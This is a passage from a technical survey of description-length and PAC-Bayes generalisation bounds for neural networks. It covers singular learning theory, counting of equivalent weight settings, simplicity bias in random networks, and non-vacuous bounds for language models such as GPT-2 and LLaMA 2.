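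One likely cause is that the noise is independent for each weight. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, so one can rise without changing the output if the other falls by the same amount. Independent noise has to be small for both weights to keep the sum accurate. Correlated noise could restrict only the sum and leave the difference between the weights as uncertain as it was under the prior. If both weights are centred on the prior mean, this halves the code length. Dziugaite and Roy suggested finding small groups of strongly dependent weights and fitting their noise jointly. The poor results of variational codes are therefore weak evidence that networks lack short descriptions, though they do show that minimising description length over a convenient family of distributions may not get close to the shortest description.

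### A learnable task with no PAC-Bayes guarantee

These remedies all try to reduce the divergence. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that in some cases no remedy can work. Their task is to learn a threshold on the whole numbers, where every number up to some unknown $k$ is labelled minus and every larger number plus. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any method that returns a threshold consistent with them to achieve an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

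Yet for every learning algorithm, sample size and limit on divergence, there is a source of examples on which the PAC-Bayes approach fails. With probability at least 1/16, either the algorithm's error is above 25% or its posterior diverges from the prior by more than the limit. This is true for every prior, including one designed by somebody who knows the source.

The proof first shows that there is a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the training examples, not on their exact positions. If the algorithm learns well, its predictions must switch from minus to plus near one of the examples. That example could have been at any of a huge number of positions, and no single prior can give much probability to all of the resulting posteriors.

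The theorem has two limits. First, the bad source depends on the algorithm. If the distribution of the inputs is known beforehand, a list of about $1/\varepsilon$ thresholds contains one that is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and a uniform prior over that list keeps the divergence to about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Second, the number of examples that the theorem requires for a meaningful PAC-Bayes bound grows very slowly with the range of numbers. It grows like the iterated logarithm, which is the number of times the logarithm must be applied before the result is 1 or less. For $2^{65536}$, which has nearly 20,000 digits, the iterated logarithm to base 2 is 5.

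So the theorem doesn't rule out useful Occam bounds for numbers that fit in ordinary computer memory. A threshold stored in 32 bits has a description length of at most 32 bits, so with 1,000 examples the zero-error Occam bound limits its error to 2.5%. The theorem does refute the idea that successful learning always comes with a small divergence from some prior. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so classical theory can explain why they are learnable without giving any of them a short description.

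### Priors built from part of the data

The most effective way to shrink the divergence is to choose a better prior, and the best information for choosing one is in the training data. To build a data-dependent prior, researchers train a network on one part of the data and centre the prior on the result. They then continue training and compute the bound on the remaining examples only. The proof applies to those examples because the prior is fixed before they are used.

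With this kind of prior, Lotfi and colleagues lowered their CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6% and their ImageNet bound from 93.5% to 40.9%. But they argue that the tighter bounds explain less, because these bounds cover only what the network learned in the second stage. If the network learned everything in the first stage, the divergence is close to zero and the bound is essentially a test on held-out data.

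They found that this is nearly what happens. When they optimised the size of the random subspace for the second stage, it came out very small because the first-stage network already fitted well. They then skipped the second stage and applied Hoeffding's inequality to the first network's error on the remaining data. The resulting bounds were at least as good as those from earlier work with data-dependent priors. A validation set gives the same kind of guarantee, and nobody regards a low validation error as an explanation of why a network generalises.

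The bound favours this outcome. Suppose 25,000 examples remain for the second stage and $\delta$ is 0.05. With no further training, the square-root bound adds 0.8 percentage points to the error measured on those examples. After a correction that takes 250 bits to describe, it adds 5.9 points. The correction therefore has to remove about five points of error before it improves the bound, and a well-trained network may not have that much error left.

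This objection hardly matters to someone who needs a guarantee on how often a network will be wrong. The guarantee is valid, much tighter, and doesn't depend on whether the first stage found something simple. Data-dependent priors also have an advantage over an ordinary test set, because the second part of the data can both improve the network and certify it. Theory supports the approach too. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Dziugaite, Roy and others that the best prior for a given first part of the data is the posterior one would expect, on average, after seeing the rest.

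The two kinds of bound also differ as codes. A prior that doesn't depend on the data gives a complete message from which a receiver can reconstruct all the training labels. With a data-dependent prior, the receiver needs the first part of the data, or the network trained on it, before decoding can start, and the bound doesn't count those bits. A prequential code counts them because it sends the first part of the data too.

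## Counting every weight setting that computes the same function

A data-dependent prior shortens a network's description by moving the prior closer to the network. Another approach leaves the prior where it is and counts more of it. Many weight settings compute the same function, so they share the same training error and the same error on new data. The Occam bound can therefore treat the function as the hypothesis and give it the combined probability of all those settings:

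$$P(f) = \sum_{w\,:\,f_w = f} P(w), \qquad L(f) = -\log_2 P(f).$$

The proof needs no changes, because the probabilities of the functions still add up to at most 1. If every weight setting takes $B$ bits and $N$ of them compute $f$, the description length falls from $B$ to $B - \log_2 N$. The bits-back argument gives the same reduction, because the sender can transmit any of the $N$ settings.

The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* applies this idea to programs and points out that a function can also be simple because many programs compute it. Suppose one function has a single 20-bit program, while another has 1,024 programs of 25 bits and none shorter. The second function has a total probability of $2^{10} \times 2^{-25} = 2^{-15}$, so it takes only 15 bits.

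On a universal computer this advantage is limited. A theorem by Leonid Levin implies that if a finite table of outputs has many long programs, it also has a short one, up to a constant that depends on the computer. The short program searches for tables with a high total probability and picks the right one from the list. An ordinary network can't search through other networks' weights like this, so combining its equivalent settings might save many more bits.

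### Reordering hidden units

The most obvious equivalent settings come from swapping hidden units along with their connections. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, a common size for MNIST, has 79,510 weights including biases, which take 318,040 bits at 4 bits each. The hidden units have $100!$ orderings, so counting all of them saves $\log_2 100!$, or about 525 bits, which is 0.17% of the description. If the units use the tanh function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, which saves another 100 bits, one per unit.

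With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the 525-bit saving lowers the binary-KL bound on the error from 97.46% to 97.45%, still above the 90% error of random guessing. The relative saving is about as small in larger networks. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, which take 4 million bits, and counting the reorderings of one layer saves about 8,500 bits, or 0.21%. A useful reduction has to come from redundancy that is specific to the function or to the way the network rounds its numbers.

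### Merging quantised networks

Eamaz and Soltanalian look for this kind of redundancy in quantised networks. They add up the prior probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every permitted input. An implementation includes the weights and the rules for rounding intermediate results. Their smallest example has three equally likely weight settings: $(-1,-1,+1)$, $(-1,+1,+1)$ and $(+1,-1,+1)$. Naming one of them takes $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If the first two behave identically, their shared behaviour has probability 2/3 and takes 0.58 bits to name, which saves exactly one bit. This saving depends on keeping the original probabilities. If the two distinct behaviours were given equal probability instead, naming either would take one bit.

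They also enumerated every $3\times3$ weight matrix in a tiny classifier with 125 possible inputs. There are 512 binary matrices, with entries of $-1$ and $1$, and 19,683 ternary matrices, which also allow 0. Each matrix could run with its intermediate results rounded to 4 bits or 8 bits, which doubles the number of implementations. On one task, 3 of the 1,024 binary implementations agreed with one another on every input, so the description length fell from 10.000 to 8.415 bits. On another, 10 of the 39,366 ternary implementations agreed, and the description length fell from 15.265 to 11.943 bits.

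A better code for the matrices captured part of this advantage without merging. When Eamaz and Soltanalian used a Huffman code, which gives shorter codewords to likelier matrices, and pooled binary with ternary networks, merging saved 1.34 bits instead of 1.63 on the first task and 1.95 instead of 3.32 on the second. In principle a code could capture the whole advantage, because they prove that a code with one representative weight setting for each behaviour is as short as the merged one. Building such a code, however, requires knowing which settings are equivalent.

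They applied the method to very small but complete language-model decoders. Six learned to copy a selected symbol from a short sequence, and another six predicted the next character of Shakespeare. Each decoder had four layers and 4-bit weight matrices. The table gives losses in bits per prediction, calculated after slightly smoothing the probabilities to keep the loss bounded.

| | Copying task | Shakespeare |
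|---|---|---|
| Learned numbers | 9,472 | 11,072 |
| Compressed length in bits | 53,560–54,816 | 87,608–87,680 |
| Bits saved by merging | 1,441–3,206 | 2,589–6,986 |
| Loss from guessing evenly | 4.00 | 6.02 |
| Bound without merging | 0.63–0.67 | 5.07–5.43 |
| Bound with merging | 0.60–0.66 | 5.04–5.36 |

All of these bounds were already non-vacuous before merging. The saving comes from the embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol at the input. The decoders store them in 16 bits and then round them more coarsely before the first layer, so many stored values have exactly the same effect. The Shakespeare guarantee covers only random passages from one fixed text.

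For larger models, the certified savings are tiny compared with the full description. Eamaz and Soltanalian changed single weights in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 and found enough equivalent variants to save 14 to 15 bits. The two matrices in that block take 4.7 to 7.5 million bits, and the bounds that count all those bits are vacuous. The method counts only variants certified as equivalent, either by proof or by testing on separate data. The true number could be far larger, so these figures don't show that GPT-2 has little redundancy.

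### Sampling random weights

For a small enough network, sampling can estimate a function's total probability without a proof of which weight settings are equivalent. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

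Counting shows that this network is extremely redundant. Its 2,001 weights take 8,004 bits at 4 bits each, but a list of outputs describes any function of its seven inputs in 128 bits. The average function therefore has about $2^{7876}$ weight settings. Reordering the units in both hidden layers accounts for only about 318 of the 7,876 bits, so the exact symmetries are a small part of the redundancy here, although a network with only seven inputs is an extreme case.

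The more surprising result is how unevenly the functions share the probability. If all $2^{128}$ were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the probability of the $r$th most common function is proportional to $1/r$:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

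On this curve, the most common function takes 6.5 bits and the thousandth most common takes 16.4. The full curve covers about 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

Zipf's law describes how the probabilities fall off, but not which functions are most probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured each function's complexity by treating its 128 answers as a string and computing the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build it. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the function's shortest Boolean formula and with measures of how sensitive its answer is to changes in the input.

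Algorithmic information theory gives a reason to expect this. A computer that knows the architecture could, in principle, list all the functions from most to least probable, and a function near the top of the list takes few bits to identify. A probable function must therefore have a short description, apart from the bits needed to describe the architecture and the way of drawing weights. In 2018 Dingle and colleagues put this into a form that researchers can test,

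$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the whole map from weights to functions. The inequality works in only one direction. A complicated function can't be common, but a simple one can be rare. It also doesn't prove that any network favours some functions over others, which is why the experiment was necessary.

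### From function probabilities to a guarantee

Valle Pérez and colleagues used these probabilities in a PAC-Bayes bound. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that randomly drawn weights classify the whole training set correctly. If a predictor draws its function from the prior, restricted to functions that fit the training set, then its KL divergence from the prior is $\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its average error $R$ satisfies

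$$-\ln(1 - R) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}.$$

Suppose random weights fit 60,000 labels with probability $2^{-8000}$. The error is then at most about 8.9%, nearly the same limit as for a single function with an 8,000-bit description. But the limit depends only on the total probability of all the functions that fit the labels, so no individual function needs a description that short.

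A probability of $2^{-8000}$ is too small to measure by sampling, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(U)$ by treating the networks as Gaussian processes, which very wide random networks approach. Their bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were relatively tight and followed the measured errors well. However, the bounds are estimates, and they apply to ordinary training only if training picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume in weight space.

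### How far the preference for simplicity goes

Some of the simplicity in these experiments is fairly trivial. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that random networks favour functions that give the same output for most inputs. They proved that in very wide networks this bias grows with the number of ReLU layers. A function that outputs 1 for only 3 of 128 inputs is simple, but a bias towards such functions does not help with a task where half of the correct outputs are 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network generalised worse as the target function became more complex, and that it failed on random functions.

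The bias also depends on how the weights are drawn. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, again used seven yes-or-no inputs, but with tanh units, one to ten hidden layers, and random weights with standard deviations from 1 to 8. Large weights can put such networks into a chaotic regime, where the preference for simple functions weakens and generalisation suffers. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, explains this by weighing the probability of each function against the number of functions. There are roughly $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is about $2^{(1-a)K}$. When $a = 1$, all levels of complexity have the same total probability. When $a = 0.9$, functions of complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as the simplest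 ones, even though each is far less likely on its own.

So a preference for simple functions has to be strong enough to offset the number of complicated ones. Engineers choose the size of the starting weights, and a bad choice can remove most of the benefit. The "inbuilt" razor therefore depends partly on good engineering practice.

The thesis also studies discrete fully connected networks, for which the description language is known exactly. Mingard proves that these networks correspond one to one with formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join conditions with "or", as in "($x_1$ and not $x_2$) or $x_3$". A function's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, further penalises long formulas and improves generalisation.

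This result shows why the choice of description language matters. Parity, the function that tests whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, can be computed by a line of Python for inputs of any length. In disjunctive normal form, the shortest formula for just seven inputs has 64 conditions with seven terms each. These networks generalise badly on parity. They favour short descriptions, but in a language where parity, which people find easy, has a description about as long as any function's can be.

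### Volumes in place of counts

With continuous weights and continuous outputs, the settings that compute exactly the same function usually have zero volume, and hence zero prior probability. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, solves this by allowing a small tolerance. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose expected loss on new data is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For losses that are smooth enough, this volume shrinks as

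$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

when $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number known as its multiplicity. A smaller $\lambda$ means that more of the weight space remains acceptable as the tolerance tightens.

The volume gives a description length in the same way as a count does. Describing the weights to tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes about $\lambda\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ nats, and the inaccuracy adds at most $n\varepsilon$ nats to the description of $n$ examples. The sum is smallest at $\varepsilon = \lambda/n$, where describing the weights takes about $\lambda \ln n$ nats for large $n$.

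In a regular model, each function corresponds to only one setting of the $d$ weights, and the loss rises in every direction away from the best setting. The acceptable weights then form an ellipsoid with volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. This gives the usual MDL code length of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ per parameter. Neural networks are singular because different weights can compute the same function and the loss can stay level in some directions, so their $\lambda$ can be much smaller than $d/2$.

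A network with two weights is enough to see the difference. Let $f(x) = abx$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn evenly from the range $-1$ to $1$, and let the average of $x^2$ be 1. If the true function is zero, the expected squared error is $a^2b^2$. The acceptable weights are those with $|ab| \le \sqrt\varepsilon$, and they take up a share

$$\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1 + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

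of the square. So $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, whereas $d/2 = 1$. For comparison, the regular model $g(x_1,x_2) = ax_1 + bx_2$, with independent inputs scaled in the same way, has an error of $a^2+b^2$ when the true function is zero. Here are the costs at a tolerance of $1/60{,}000$:

| Model | True function | Share of the square | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ax_1 + bx_2$ | zero | 0.0013% | 16.2 bits |
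| $abx$ | $\tfrac12 x$ | 0.28% | 8.5 bits |
| $abx$ | zero | 2.7% | 5.2 bits |

The model $abx$ has two weights, but its function depends only on their product, the slope, which roughly halves the description length. The zero function has an even shorter description. For a slope of $\tfrac12$, the exact solutions form a curve along which $a$ rises as $b$ falls. For a slope of zero, either weight can be zero while the other takes any value, so the solutions form two crossing lines, with extra near-solutions around the crossing. In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, uses the word "degeneracy" for any failure of the map from weights to functions to be one-to-one. Symmetries that act the same way on every function, such as reordering units, are only one kind of degeneracy.

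Watanabe also proved that a Bayesian predictor, which averages over all weight settings according to how well each explains the data, has an expected excess loss of about $\lambda/n$ nats per example when $n$ is large. This predicts the error itself, whereas an Occam bound only gives an upper limit. But the result describes an idealised learner in the limit of infinite data, and estimating $\lambda$ for a trained network doesn't guarantee anything about that network's error.

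The preferred solution can also change as data accumulate. Suppose one group of weights has a loss of 0.50 nats per example and $\lambda = 10$, and another has a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda = 50$. To leading order, their total code lengths are $0.50n + 10\ln n$ and $0.49n + 50\ln n$. The first group gives the shorter code up to about 42,600 examples, and the second gives the shorter code after that. A Bayesian learner would switch fairly abruptly from the simpler solution to the more accurate one.

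### The learning coefficient in language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned the volume law into an explicit two-part code. The sender and receiver agree on a finite set of distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can express is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them in KL divergence. Each distribution in the set gets a probability proportional to the volume of weights close to it, so a distribution that many weights approximate has a short codeword. With $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/n$, the message is longer than one coded with the true distribution by

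$$\lambda\ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

nats, plus a term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The theorem assumes independent examples and a network that can express the true distribution exactly.

This code is a mathematical construction that nobody could use in practice, because it requires the volumes. For practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. If a computer rounds all $d$ weights to a grid, each grid cell should have no more volume than the acceptable region, which suggests that each weight needs about

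$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. But a cell can have a small volume and still stick out of the region. If a model has two weights and only one of them matters, then $\lambda = 1/2$ and the formula gives $\tfrac14\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$ bits per weight. The weight that matters actually needs $\tfrac12\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$, and a uniform grid spends the same on the other one.

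Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of open language models that all trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different points in training. For each one they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They also estimated a local version of $\lambda$ by sampling weights near the trained weights $w^*$, using noisy gradient steps and a penalty for moving away. The estimate is

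$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. If the loss rises a lot when the weights wander, few nearby settings are acceptable and the estimate is high.

For every model, the number of rounding levels required rose with $\hat\lambda$, and straight lines fitted the relationship with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 over a wide range of checkpoints. The researchers excluded checkpoints outside that range. The fit is impressive for two such different measurements, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves, so anything else that grew steadily during training might also have fitted well. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels,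 whereas these lines were fitted to the number of levels itself.

Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in the training of the 6.9-billion-weight model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected results, but adding noise of a fixed size did not, perhaps because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads gave curves so irregular that the researchers didn't compare them with $\hat\lambda$.

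A more serious problem is that the estimates are only in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of weights. If $\lambda$ were 500 and there were 100 million training passages, the leading term of the description would be about 13,300 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes. That is hard to believe for a model that can use tens of thousands of words. The bounded term that the theorem leaves out could be very large for a network of this size, and the estimates may be far too low. Urdshals and colleagues call the estimates unrealistic and note that they change with the noise setting, so they compare them only within a single model and with the same settings.

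Another difficulty is the assumption that examples are independent, which the words of a text are not. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full passage that the model reads at once as a single example. This is reasonable for the original training on text, but they acknowledge that it doesn't cover what models gain from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### The geometry doesn't choose the functions

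Singular learning theory explains how a model with many weights can behave like one with few, but not why the functions with large volumes should be the ones that fit real data. In the model $f(x) = abx$, the zero function has the largest volume, which matches most people's idea of simplicity. If the model is instead $f(x) = (\tfrac12 + ab)\,x$, the same calculation gives 5.2 bits for $\tfrac12 x$ and 8.5 bits for the zero function, so $\tfrac12 x$ now has the larger volume. Both models can express these two functions, and the theory applies equally well to either model.

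This is the continuous counterpart of designing a code around a favourite network. The volumes depend on the architecture and the prior, and someone still has to show that the architecture suits the data. The Oxford experiments address this directly for tiny networks by identifying which functions are most probable.

### Simple but not short

*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) argues that a preference for short programs is only part of a Bayesian learner's preference for simplicity, though researchers often treat the two as the same. In its central example, a universal computer reads a program from a tape and has some probability of misreading each symbol. The learner adjusts these probabilities as well as the program, so the space of possible programs becomes continuous and has a learning coefficient.

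Suppose one symbol of a correct program is misread with a small probability $h$. If a single misreading can change the output, the loss grows like $h^2$, and the symbol adds $\tfrac12$ to the learning coefficient. If a single misreading never changes the output, Murfet shows that the loss grows at most like $h^3$, so the symbol adds no more than $\tfrac13$. With 60,000 examples, that is at most about 5.3 bits instead of 7.9. A program that tolerates errors can therefore receive a higher probability than another program of the same length that fits the data equally well.

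Running a program several times and taking a majority vote can make it tolerate errors, but also makes it slower. Murfet suggests looking at "backup heads", parts of a transformer that take over when another part fails, but doesn't claim that neural networks learn to use majority votes.

The example shows that counting the symbols in one program isn't enough. It doesn't rule out description length in general, because the volume around a program also defines a code, in which error-tolerant programs have shorter codewords. In 2024 Murfet thought that singular learning theory could probably support a general version of MDL, but that nobody had worked one out. The following year, Urdshals and colleagues, including Murfet, supplied one with their two-part code.

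On a more optimistic view, weight space is itself a programming language with limited time and memory. If a computer's programs are all 1,000 bits long and equally likely, and a function needs only 100 of those bits, the other 900 can take any values. At least $2^{900}$ programs then compute the function, so its total probability is at least $2^{-100}$. A uniform prior over long programs therefore favours functions that short programs can compute, which makes it essentially Solomonoff's prior. Similarly, if a function needs only some of a network's weights, the rest can vary and the function occupies a large volume of weight space. Bayesian learning over weights would then approximate Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction using relatively little computation, and the function's volume would limit the total prediction error even on inputs from a new source.

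The quality of the approximation depends on translating between the two languages. Translating networks into programs is probably easy, because the program can state the architecture once and then list the weights to the necessary precision. Translating programs into networks requires any function with a short program to also occupy a large volume in weight space, with the translation adding only a fixed number of bits. This can't be true of every architecture, because the argument's definition of a network includes families of polynomials. It might be true of networks that can imitate a general computer, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps, but nobody has proved it.

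The main obstacle to a proof is that unused weights are rarely free to vary. A computer never reads the padding after a program on its tape, but a spare weight in a network usually feeds into the computation, so it has to be close to zero or something else has to cancel its effect. The known constructions therefore multiply the length of the program by some factor instead of adding a constant. If each bit of a program shrank the volume of weight settings by three bits, a factor of eight, a function with an 8,000-bit program would take 24,000 bits in the network's language. With 60,000 examples and no training errors, the zero-error bound would then rise from about 9% to about 28%.

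## Bounds for language models

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If the model gives the actual next token probability $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$, the number of bits needed to encode that token with the model's probabilities. Guessing evenly among $V$ tokens always gives a loss of $\log_2 V$, which is 15.62 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A bound on the average loss is vacuous if it is above $\log_2 V$.

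The Occam bound needs two changes before it applies to language models, because their log loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent.

### Mixing in a uniform guess

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform guess:

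$$p_s = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. Mixing raises the loss on any token by at most $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and GPT-2's vocabulary, the worst possible loss is 22.3 bits and mixing adds at most 0.015 bits per token. With $\alpha = 50\%$, the worst possible loss falls to 16.6 bits, but mixing can add 1 bit per token. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ and kept the best. Recording that choice adds 3 bits to the description.

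The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original model could have an enormous expected loss because it gives almost no probability to a few rare tokens.

### Whole documents as examples

To get independent examples, Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one example and averaged the loss over its tokens. Their dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. With a loss range of 22 bits, the bound guarantees a generalisation gap of at most one bit only if the model's description is at most about 47,000 bits long. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, this is about one bit for every 2,600 weights.

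They reached this level of compression by combining two methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers normally use for fine-tuning, keeps a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a rank-4 update has 6,144 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. Lotfi and colleagues then trained those numbers in a random subspace, as in the earlier work on images, so the whole network depended on a list of between 5,000 and 200,000 numbers. These are the results in bits per token:

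| Method | Bound | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank and subspace | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low rank only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Guessing evenly | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The bound of 12.12 bits was the first non-vacuous one for a large language model, but the compression badly damaged the model. The compressed model's loss of 10.53 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1,500 tokens, compared with about 20 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound is 7.8 bits above the ordinary model's loss, and 6.2 of those bits come from the increase in loss caused by compression.

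The bounds depended on structure in the text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds became worse, and the bound on how often the model's top guess is wrong became vacuous. They also report that larger models compress better and have better bounds. The evidence for this is weak, because the bounds for five models with 124 to 849 million weights all lay between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and the bounds on how often the top guess is wrong showed no clear trend.

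### Single tokens as examples

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token. Take a fixed model and a position in the text. Before the source draws the next token, the model has some expected loss there, and afterwards it has an actual loss. The difference between the two averages zero whatever the earlier text was. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses and chooses each stake after seeing the earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits martingales in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent terms. Dividing up $\delta$ among the models as before gives, for $D$ tokens and a loss range of $\Delta$ bits,

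$$\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss on } X_k \mid x_{<k}\big] \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2D}},$$

where $x_{<k}$ is the text before position $k$ and $\hat R(h)$ is the average training loss.

With 9 billion tokens, a gap of one bit now allows a description of about 52 million bits, over a thousand times more than before. The random subspace is no longer necessary, and rounding the weights of an ordinary trained model is enough. The smallest GPT-2 had a bound of 7.61 bits after rounding and still wrote good text. For larger models, Lotfi and colleagues used published versions of LLaMA 2 with 2-bit weights and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens called Amber:

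| Model | Bound on loss, in bits | Bound on wrong top guesses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing evenly | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model fits the text best but has the worst bound. At 2 bits per weight, its description takes about 140 billion bits, which adds about 4 bits to the bound if the loss range is 20 bits. Meta has not said exactly what text it used to train LLaMA 2, so Amber may differ from that text. The bound is still valid because it covers every model that has a codeword, but it measures how well LLaMA 2 fits Amber and is less useful for explaining why LLaMA 2 didn't overfit its own training data.

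GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits is also lower than the bounds Lotfi and colleagues computed in the same way for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of counts for the last few tokens. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Using two raised the bound to 15.3 bits because the table grew so quickly. GPT-2's bound kept improving with more context.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features inside the model instead of bits in its weights, but its bound for the smallest GPT-2 was 14.84 bits.

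### The same contexts with new next tokens

The token-level bound limits the expected loss if the source redrew the next token at each position in the training text, with everything before that token unchanged. It doesn't cover contexts that are absent from the training text, so it doesn't bound the expected loss on new text.

How much this matters depends on how predictable the text is. If the earlier tokens always determined the next one, drawing it again would change nothing, and the gap would be zero for every model, even a lookup table that is useless on any other text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that real text is far from this extreme. They used LLaMA 2 to estimate the spread of possible next tokens in Amber and found it large, especially at the start of a sentence. They also estimated the redrawn loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on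 other tasks. The correlation is weaker evidence, because almost anything that improves steadily with model size would correlate with accuracy.

In some applications, the task is to redraw a token in a known context. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change single amino acids. For a small model trained on antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

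### Models that grow along with their data

The LLaMA 2 bounds get worse with size because the amount of text is fixed. In practice, developers train larger models on more text. For a given amount of computation, training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi and colleagues derived a token-level bound for models trained this way.

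Suppose a model has $N$ weights, $D$ training tokens and $b$ bits per weight after quantisation. Its complexity $C$ is the length of its description in nats per training token:

$$C = \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2 + \frac1D\ln\frac{|K|}{\delta}.$$

Here $|K|$ is the number of settings tried when tuning the inequality, about a thousand, so the second term is negligible when $D$ is in the billions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the smoothed and quantised model's expected loss on redrawn tokens satisfies

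$$R_{sq} \le \hat R + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + (\hat R_q - \hat R),$$

where $\hat R$ and $\hat R_q$ are the training losses before and after quantisation.

Azuma's inequality multiplies the whole loss range by $\sqrt{C/2}$. Finzi and colleagues proved a sharper inequality that multiplies the range by $C$, which is much smaller than $\sqrt{C/2}$ when $C$ is well below 1. Their inequality multiplies only the loss variation, $\Sigma$, by $\sqrt C$. The loss variation measures how far the actual losses differ from the losses expected under the model's own probabilities.

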